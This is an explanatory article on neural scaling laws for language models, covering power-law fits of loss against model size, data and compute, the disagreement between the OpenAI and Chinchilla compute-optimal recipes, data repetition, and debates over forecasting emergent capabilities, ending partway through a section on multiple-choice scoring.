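# Neural scaling laws and the forecasting of AI capabilities

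## What is a neural scaling law, and how was it discovered?

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's prediction error to the network's size, the amount of data it learns from and the amount of computing used to train it. Researchers obtain these formulas by training many networks at different scales and fitting a curve to the results. Most of the curves are power laws, in which every tenfold increase in resources cuts the error by the same fraction.

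AI developers use scaling laws to plan expensive training runs from the results of cheap ones. Forecasters use them to argue more broadly that if error falls predictably with resources, and resources grow predictably, then progress in AI is predictable too. That argument must also connect lower prediction error to particular abilities, and an amount of computing to a calendar date. The first questions, though, are what the formulas measure and how good the evidence for them is.

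### Loss, scale and power laws

Most of the networks discussed here are language models, which learn by predicting text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Its *loss* measures how well those probabilities match the text that actually follows, and a lower loss means a better match. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. It is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

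Suppose a model predicts each word of "The dog chased the ball" in turn and gives the correct words probabilities of 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.50 and 0.10. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 3.91, 4.61, 0.69 and 2.30. The loss is their average, 2.90, the same as if the model had given every word a probability of about 5.5 per cent. A second model that gave each word twice the probability would have a loss of 2.21, because doubling a probability lowers its negative logarithm by 0.69. Researchers measure loss on text that the model did not train on, since a model can memorise its training text.

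The scale of a training run has three measures. Model size (N) is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Dataset size (D) is the amount of text the model learns from, counted in tokens. Compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly 6 × N × D for a standard language model. For example, training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Training here means pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text.

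In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another:

L = A × x^(−α)

In the power law L = Ax^(−α), L is the loss, x is the scale (parameters, tokens or compute), A is a constant and α is the exponent, which sets how steeply loss falls. With A = 10 and α = 0.5, the loss is 1 when x is 100, 0.1 when x is 10,000 and 0.01 when x is a million. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log A − α log x, so the power law is a straight line with slope −α on a graph with logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor. Extending the line to a larger x, which is called extrapolation, predicts the loss of a training run that nobody has done yet.

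No model could know for certain what name a novelist will give a character, so some loss will always remain. Many formulas add a constant, E, for this irreducible loss, which gives L = E + A × x^(−α). Only the reducible part, L − E, then makes a straight line, while the total loss curves and flattens towards E. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted the losses of six published language models with and without the constant, and found that leaving it out made the exponent too small by nearly a factor of two.

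### The Baidu experiments

Power-law learning curves, which plot error against the amount of training data, are older than today's language models. Cortes and colleagues fitted them in 1994 to decide whether a neural network was worth training in full, as Viering and Loog (2021) recount in *The Shape of Learning Curves*. In 2001 Banko and Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words on increasingly large parts of a billion-word corpus, and the errors also appear to follow a power law. Each of these studies covered a single application. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), a team at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the first broad test in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, measuring learning curves in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition.

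For each task they took a leading network design and a large dataset, shuffled the data, and cut it into shards, each about twice the size of the last (0.1 per cent of the data, then 0.2, then 0.4, and so on). The largest shard was roughly 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. On the smallest shard they trained many variants of the network, with different numbers of layers and units, and kept the one that did best on a separate validation set. For each larger shard they projected how big the best model should be, trained a range of candidates around that size, and again kept the best. In most cases they also varied settings such as the learning rate. The work took roughly 50 years of GPU time (a GPU is a type of chip used to train neural networks).

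Searching for the best model size at each data size made the lines straight. A network of fixed size runs out of capacity as data grows, and its curve flattens. In speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Connecting the best models' results across data sizes gives a longer straight stretch, and Hestness and colleagues report its slope as the exponent, including the minus sign. The last column below is calculated from the exponent and assumes no irreducible error.

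| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | wrong tokens | −0.128 | about 220 times |
| Language model, words | loss | −0.066 | about 39,000 times |
| Language model, characters | loss | −0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Image classification | wrong first guess (top-1) | −0.309 | about 9 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | −0.299 | about 10 times |
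| Earlier theory | various | −0.5 or −1 | 4 times or 2 times |

Earlier theory had mostly dealt with problems that have a fixed number of unknowns. For example, when a coin's bias is estimated by averaging tosses, the error shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of tosses, an exponent of −0.5. If the loss is the squared error, the exponent is −1. Nearly all of the measured exponents were much closer to zero, and the theory did not explain them. They also depended on how error was measured. For the same networks and images, the exponent changed from −0.309 to −0.488 when Hestness and colleagues counted a classification as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses, instead of only its first guess.

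For word models, the exponent is more precisely −0.0656. Halving the loss requires multiplying the data by a factor m for which m^(−0.0656) = ½, so m = 2^(1/0.0656), or about 39,000. A model trained on one billion words would need 39 trillion. Merely doubling the data lowers the loss by 4.4 per cent. Still, halving the loss is a very large improvement. In the example of the dog and the ball, it would raise the typical probability of the right word from 5.5 per cent to 23 per cent. The 39,000-fold figure is also a long extrapolation, because the word models trained on shards that spanned a 400-fold range, over which the fitted line drops by only about a third. If the irreducible loss exceeds half of the starting loss, no amount of data will halve the loss.

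### Lower curves, but not steeper ones

Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures and better optimizers (the procedures that adjust the parameters during training) lowered the whole curve but barely changed its slope. For word models, two versions of the LSTM, a standard network for sequences at the time, had almost the same slope as the recurrent highway network, which is built quite differently. For character models, replacing plain gradient descent with a newer optimizer, Adam, lowered the loss by about 5 per cent at every data size but changed the exponent only from −0.0936 to −0.0954.

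The line is so shallow that reducing loss by 5 per cent takes about 1.7 times as much data, whether the dataset is small or huge. A better design therefore has the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor, and does not change the rate at which further data reduces loss.

Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had not yet found anything that changed the slope, which does not prove that nothing can. They suggested looking at how researchers select and filter data. Some newer evidence suggests that the slope is not fixed. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers, the design behind current language models, and changed the rule that ties a network's starting values and learning rates to its width. The exponent for model size rose from about 0.35 to about 0.5. They call this result preliminary, and their networks had only two to four layers.

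The best model size also grew predictably with the amount of data, but more slowly. For most of the word models, the best parameter count rose about fivefold when the data increased tenfold. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) later gave conflicting answers to a different question, which is how large a model should be when compute, rather than data, is the limit.

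### Three regions of a learning curve

The straight line does not run the whole length of a learning curve. Hestness and colleagues divide the curve into three regions.

In the small data region, the network has too little to learn from and does no better than guessing. The image data had 1,000 categories, so random guessing gives a loss of −ln(1/1,000), or about 6.9. Networks trained on fewer than roughly 25 images per category stayed near that loss. A researcher who tested only datasets this small would have concluded that more data doesn't help.

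The power-law region comes next. In principle, it ends in the irreducible error region, where the curve flattens because the remaining error comes from true unpredictability and from faults in the data, such as wrong labels. Hestness and colleagues reached this last region only in toy problems, so the level at which error would stop falling was unknown for all of their real applications.

A flattening curve is therefore hard to interpret. It may mean that the floor is near, or that the model is too small or badly tuned. The word models began to drift off the line at 10 per cent of the dataset and the character models at 2 per cent. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap.

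### Why power laws arise

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) sets out one leading hypothesis, that scaling laws reflect the statistical structure of the data and not just the learning algorithm. Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) gives the simplest version, in which the learner only memorises. Each example is an item with a label, such as a word and its part of speech. The learner stores every pair, so it fails only on items it hasn't seen before. Its error after n examples is therefore the probability that the next item is new.

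Now suppose the items follow Zipf's law, as words in a text roughly do, so a few are very common and a great many are rare. Let the frequency of the i-th most common item be proportional to 1/i^(1+a), for some positive a. After n examples, the learner has probably seen every item with a frequency above 1/n, meaning those ranked up to about n^(1/(1+a)). The remaining error is the combined frequency of all rarer items, which is proportional to n^(−a/(1+a)), a power law. With a = 1, the exponent is 0.5. With a = 0.1, where rare items make up far more of the total, it is 0.09. Most new examples then repeat what the learner already knows, and the error falls slowly.

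Hutter shows that the shape of the error curve depends on how the data are distributed. For example, if there are a fixed number of equally common items, the error falls exponentially, which is faster than any power law. He calls the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", since it cannot generalise from one item to a similar one, but believes it captures a real reason for the observed laws.

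In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to neural networks. They treat a task as a long list of patterns, ranked by frequency, and assume that a network learns the common ones first. A frontier separates the learned patterns from the unlearned, and the reducible loss is the combined frequency of the unlearned patterns. More data moves the frontier outwards because it contains rarer patterns. More parameters let the network store more patterns, and longer training gives it time to learn the rare ones. Each resource yields a power law with its own exponent, and the exponent for data equals Hutter's. The experiments agree closely with the formulas, but they use synthetic data generated to follow Zipf's law, so they support the derivation more than any claim about real text.

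Zipf's law cannot be the whole explanation. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of 8,000 points with randomly placed links. The data contained no power law, but the loss still followed power laws in both model size and the amount of data.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the measured slope for real language, which neither Hutter nor Zou and colleagues do. Words far apart are only faintly related, and detecting a faint relation takes a lot of data, so more data lets a model use words from further back. They measure how quickly the relation between tokens fades with distance (an exponent β) and how quickly the next token becomes less uncertain as the context lengthens (an exponent γ). The theory then gives a data exponent of γ/(2β), with no parameters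 to fit. This prediction closely matched the curves of two types of transformer on a collection of children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, though two modest datasets are limited evidence.

### Power laws judged by eye

Whether the curves are power laws is less settled than the name "law" implies. In a review of decades of work on learning curves, Viering and Loog object that Hestness and colleagues tried no other formula and did not report how well the power law fitted. They make much the same criticism of Kaplan and colleagues. Many smooth curves look straight on logarithmic axes if the range is short enough. For other types of learning program, other curves have sometimes fitted better. In one study of decision trees on 121 datasets, an exponential curve fitted best in 64 cases and a power law in 13. Viering and Loog conclude only that the power law is a good candidate.

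The Baidu procedure has a related weakness. When results deviated from the straight line, the researchers took this as a sign of poor tuning and searched harder for better settings. They had practical reasons to do this, and the search often succeeded, but their test of the line was not entirely independent of their belief in it.

Barkeshli and colleagues have since made part of the missing comparison by testing power laws against exponentials. Within the range they measured, power laws fitted the data-scaling curves with 50 to 100 times less squared error, and they also fitted the model-size curves clearly better in all but one case.

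Even if loss follows a power law, extrapolating it is difficult. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training results and looked for alternative power-law fits that matched the data at least as well as the one the usual method returns. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the dataset. Some of that spread arises because the usual method often stops short of the best fit, but better fitting does not always remove it. In a synthetic example, two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

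## How should a computing budget be split between model size and data?

The 6 in the formula C = 6 × N × D is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. On a fixed budget, a larger model must therefore be trained on less text. For example, 6 × 10²¹ operations can train one billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or ten billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Loss is higher than necessary if the model is too small to learn what the text contains, or so large that the budget covers too little text. Researchers call the split with the lowest loss compute-optimal. The two best-known studies of this split disagreed, and for about two years the largest training runs followed the one that turned out to be wrong.

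### The OpenAI laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted three power laws, each for a case in which only one resource holds the model back:

- Model size, with ample data: L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- Data, with a large model: L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
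- Compute, split in the best way: L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

In the third law, C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5 per cent, doubling the data lowers it by 6 per cent, and using ten times the compute lowers it by 11 per cent. None of the laws has a term for irreducible loss. The compute law fitted the results over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and a model with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

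Large models also reached any given loss with fewer tokens than small ones. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute, C, should go into model size, N, with the best N growing as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. They also concluded that training should stop early, while the loss is still about 10 per cent above the level the model would eventually reach.

Developers built their models accordingly. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

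### A contradiction inside the formulas

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold forever. Under their recipe, data grows with compute C roughly as C^0.26. The data law then implies that loss can fall no faster than about C^(−0.025), but the compute law predicts that it falls as C^(−0.050). The two laws are compatible at one petaflop/s-day, where the compute law predicts a loss of 2.66 and the data law gives 1.98 as the lowest loss any model could reach with the recipe's 40 billion tokens. With enough compute, however, the loss predicted by the compute law must drop below the minimum set by the data law.

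They put the crossing near 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, with about 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of about 1.7, and warned that it could be ten times higher or lower. Their rounded constants put it nearer 10⁵, which is within that range. They said the more obvious reading was that at least one of the laws would fail by then, but they also speculated that a transformer at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in text. They thought the crossing was many orders of magnitude away. Gopher, which DeepMind described in 2021, took 5.76 × 10²³ operations to train, or about 6,700 petaflop/s-days, roughly two-thirds of their 10⁴ estimate.

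### Three estimates from DeepMind

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revisited the question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

First, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best N grew as C^0.50. Next, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against model size, the losses for one budget form a valley, and the bottom of the valley is the best size. This gave C^0.49. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the results:

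L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. The best split is the one that minimizes the sum of these terms for a fixed computing budget, which can be found with calculus.

1. The budget fixes the data once the size is chosen: D = C/(6N).
2. Substituting this into the formula leaves only N to choose: L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β.
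3. At the lowest point the slope with respect to N is zero. Setting it to zero and multiplying through by N gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
4. Solving for N gives N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The data is then D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)).

A computing budget is best split when the extra loss from limited model size and the extra loss from limited data, each weighted by its exponent, are equal (step 3). If the model-size term is much smaller, the model is too big for its data. How the split changes with scale depends only on the exponents (step 4). When α and β are equal, parameters (N) and tokens both grow as the square root of compute (C). The fitted exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so N grows as about C^0.46.

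For ten times the compute, the OpenAI recipe increases parameters about 5.5 times and tokens 1.8 times, while the DeepMind recipe increases both about 3.2 times. The gap widens as compute grows. For a thousand times the compute, the OpenAI recipe increases parameters 155 times and tokens 6.5 times, while the DeepMind recipe increases both 32 times.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

By these estimates, Gopher was about four times too large for its budget. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0. A panel of forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4 per cent by June 2023. Chinchilla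 also needed about a quarter as much compute to run.

The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer and stored its parameters at higher precision, changes that improved performance in separate experiments. It was also trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include passages from the tests. A smaller experiment avoided most of these problems by training two models with the same set-up and a budget of 10²¹ operations each. The model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size DeepMind recommended, outperformed the one with 4.74 billion, close to the size OpenAI recommended.

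The fitted formula shows where Gopher's budget went. With the coefficients in the paper's appendix (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7), it gives these rounded values:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Ten times Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Loss from finite model size | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.056 |
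| Loss from finite data | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Total loss, including E | 1.993 | 1.937 | 1.865 |

Gopher's limited data added nearly five times as much to its loss as its limited size did. Chinchilla's smaller size raised the loss a little, but its additional data lowered it by far more. The last column shows the effect of another tenfold increase in compute. Total loss falls by about 4 per cent, but the reducible part falls from 0.247 to 0.175, or by nearly 30 per cent. Both percentages describe the same improvement, so a forecast that quotes only one can make progress look nearly stalled or very fast.

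### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their different result to the learning-rate schedule in the OpenAI runs. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run because the loss drops as the steps shrink. The OpenAI runs mostly used one schedule, planned for about 130 billion tokens. Partway through such a run, the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned to stop there, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed to a difference in model size. Many of the OpenAI models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million, and the best size does not follow an exactly straight line across the two ranges.

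Later work supports the point about size but finds that the learning-rate decay schedule explains little of the discrepancy. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced the OpenAI result and then removed its three causes one at a time: compute in the network's last layer that the OpenAI team had not counted, a warm-up that was too long for small models, and optimizer settings not tuned for each scale. After these corrections, their exponent agreed with DeepMind's even when the learning rate did not decay.

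The warm-up is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. In the OpenAI runs it lasted 3,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, any model with fewer than about 79 million parameters should have finished training before the warm-up ended. Small models therefore seemed to need more data than they did, which made the best model size at small budgets look too small and its growth with compute look too steep.

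Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding matrix, which holds a list of numbers for every token in a model's vocabulary, out of N because the curves were cleaner without it. This makes little difference for a large model. Their 48-layer model had 1.47 billion counted parameters and 82 million uncounted, but a two-layer model had 0.39 million counted and 6.6 million uncounted. From the smaller model to the larger, the counted parameters grow 3,750-fold, while the true total grows only 224-fold. When Pearce and Song simulated the DeepMind study with OpenAI's way of counting and OpenAI's small models, they got an exponent close to OpenAI's.

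None of these choices looked like an error in the fit, and the curves they produced were straight. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of such studies, that the equation, the training set-up and the fitting method can each change a study's conclusions, including the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

### An error in the Chinchilla formula

The DeepMind paper also had a flaw in its third method, which favoured smaller models than the other two and gave 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget where the first method gave 67 billion. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training results from a published graph, reading each loss from the colour of a dot, and refitted the formula. They found that the published coefficients did not fit the recovered data. The DeepMind paper had also put the exponent for model size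 between 0.454 and 0.455, a range so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

There were two causes. The fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it reached the best fit, as one of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The corrected formula is:

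L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The correction strengthens the case for the paper's main advice. The published coefficients imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, in line with the first two methods and with Chinchilla itself. The best N now grows as C^0.51. For Chinchilla's budget, the corrected formula gives 73 billion parameters, close to the 70 billion DeepMind used.

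The correction matters more for forecasts of future loss. The old and new formulas predict losses of 1.94 and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of 2 per cent. But the new formula has a higher floor, so the reducible part of the loss is 0.157 instead of 0.247, which leaves over a third less room for improvement. Under the new formula, ten times the compute lowers total loss by 2.7 per cent, though it removes 34 per cent of the reducible part. Even the corrected coefficients are individually uncertain. B, for example, is estimated at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293.

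### When the text runs out

Under the DeepMind recipe's first method, a model with one trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens of text, and one with ten trillion parameters needs 216 trillion. Almost all of the data in the original experiments was new to the model, so the formula treats repeated tokens the same as new ones. Developers without enough good text must reuse it, and each full pass over a dataset is called an epoch.

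Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that repeating the data for up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as training on an equal amount of new text. The benefit then fades, and at around 40 epochs further repetition no longer helps. They advised using extra compute to train smaller models for more epochs than the Chinchilla formula would suggest.

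Newer studies reach the opposite conclusion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text at the expense of predicting new text. The penalty grows with model size and with how often the data is repeated. Past a certain point, more repetition raises the loss, and extra compute is better used on a larger model. Strong weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling parameters towards zero, cut the overfitting coefficient by about 70 per cent. Advice from models trained with ordinary settings may therefore not apply to models that use it.

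In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) find that the best model size for a fixed dataset keeps growing with compute, as long as weight decay grows too and the budget supports an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. The Chinchilla ratio would limit a model trained on five trillion tokens to 250 billion parameters. Under their law, the best total across the ensemble at 10²⁹ operations is about 7,000 times as many. That budget is about 170,000 times Gopher's, and they report checking their training settings at only 16 times the compute used in the fit.

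Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, replace the formula with one that separates the number of unique examples, D, from the total number seen, T:

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three terms of h represent the effects of too small a model, too little training, and overfitting. The overfitting term rises with N and does not shrink with more training, so on a finite dataset, increasing the model beyond a certain size makes the result worse even with unlimited compute. This conflicts with the approach of Vegesna and colleagues, who keep enlarging their models and limit overfitting with stronger weight decay and ensembles. Bryant and Liu tested their formula on training results they had left out of the fit, and it had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons. The formula gives the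 Chinchilla split when data is free, and shifts towards less unique data and more epochs as data becomes more expensive.

Repetition is also uneven in real datasets, where some documents appear many times and most only once. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) finds that repeating a medium-sized part of the data an intermediate number of times does more damage than repeating a large part a few times or a tiny part very often. A single epoch count therefore cannot describe the effect of repetition.

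### Scaling laws inside a laboratory

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how one developer deals with these complications. Its model has a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them for any one token, so N is no longer a single number. The team trains a series of increasingly large models and fits the loss of a baseline design as L = E + A·C^(−α). It then judges each proposed change by how much compute the baseline would need to match it. A gain of 1.3 means that the baseline would need 30 per cent more. Measuring this at several sizes exposes changes that help only small models. The team also shrinks the datasets for the small runs so that they repeat text as often as the final run will.

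Such precautions matter because loss changes little near the best model size, which makes it a poor guide to the best split. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, Gopher's loss was only 1.3 per cent higher than Chinchilla's, yet a well-split run could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. A curve can therefore fit every measured loss closely and still leave the best split uncertain, and the uncertainty grows as the curve is extended further beyond the data. DeepMind's first and third methods gave 20 billion and 27 billion tokens for a model with one billion parameters, but 216 trillion and 1,426 trillion for one with ten trillion. Forecasters who extend a scaling law face the same risk. The OpenAI compute law fitted its data over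 eight orders of magnitude, but the advice drawn from those experiments was still wrong for the models that developers built next.

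## Does predictable loss mean predictable capability?

The formulas of Kaplan and Hoffmann predict how well a model will guess the next token, but forecasters usually want to know other things, such as whether it will write working code or pass an exam. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", just as an economy's smooth growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it. They left it to later research to find out whether lower loss improves results on useful tasks, which researchers call downstream tasks.

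### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early test at full scale. While GPT-4 was still in training, OpenAI used much smaller models to make two kinds of forecast about it.

The first forecast was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible term to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without looking at partial results. The final loss was very close to the predicted value.

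The second was about coding ability, measured on HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power law in compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered a prediction for each group before GPT-4's training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four of the others were almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

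The method only works for problems that small models sometimes solve, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model used in it had solved at least once in many attempts. The forecast shows that OpenAI could predict the growth of an ability that small models already had to a slight degree, but not that anyone could have predicted the first appearance of an ability.

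OpenAI also gave an example of a result that was hard to predict. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, models must judge whether a bet was a good decision given its odds, regardless of how it turned out. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecaster who extended the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

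### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Other abilities had already appeared without much warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near the level of random guessing until models reach some threshold of scale, then rise well above chance, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict the rise.

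GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, at 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues noted that better data or training could lower these thresholds.

Scores that stay flat as models grow can still rise at larger scales. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing without a major design change, once it reached 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

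Wei and colleagues also saw a possible flaw in this evidence. Many of the tests gave no credit for partly correct answers, which could hide gradual progress. On six of the emergent tasks, they found that loss was already falling in small models whose scores were close to random. They did not think the scoring fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred in tasks where the model only had to choose a category, and because they could not tell from the loss at what scale the score would rise.

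### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this suspicion into a general argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

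| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The first three columns change gradually, while the last goes from almost no answers right to almost all. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model in the top row gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will usually score zero on a 100-question test.

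The same arithmetic suggests how to extrapolate such a score. Taking logarithms gives −ln(accuracy) = 10 × loss. If the loss on these tokens follows a power law with no irreducible part, then −ln(accuracy) follows a power law with the same exponent. OpenAI fitted this form to HumanEval. The formula is only approximate because real tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge.

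"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in capability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on long answers jumped with scale, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. A much larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models scored above chance.

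Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities others had identified there appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That share is weak evidence by itself, since a widely used score would account for many of the jumps anyway. Rescoring the same outputs gives better evidence. Jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. The researchers also produced a jump on purpose. Networks that compress and rebuild images improved smoothly in average error, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when only images below an error cutoff counted as successes.

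Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use even though it is close. He wrote that a smoother score would be valuable if it could predict the strict one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He also pointed to a task, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, in which the loss itself bends sharply. The computer scientist Tianshi Li objected in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) that the Stanford team had not explained how to predict which scores will improve abruptly, or when.

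These positions conflict less than the word "mirage" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not deny that language models can have emergent abilities. They claim only that some reported cases come from the choice of score. The practical change is also still abrupt, even if the underlying change is smooth. Between the second and fourth rows of the table, a tool goes from nearly always failing to succeeding more often than not. It helps forecasters to measure small models finely enough to detect success rates far below 1 per cent. OpenAI did this for HumanEval by sampling many attempts. HumanEval gives no credit for a function that only partly works, so at least one strict score has proved predictable in advance.

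### From likelihood to multiple-choice accuracy

Partial credit does not solve the problem for multiple-choice tests, which are among the most common benchmarks. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined five families of models on twelve such benchmarks and followed each score through the steps of its calculation:

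1. The model gives the right answer a log-likelihood, the logarithm of its probability among everything the model could have written.
2. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed choices gives the right answer's share.
4. The model's choice is the option with the largest share, and it scores 1 if that option is right and 0 if not.

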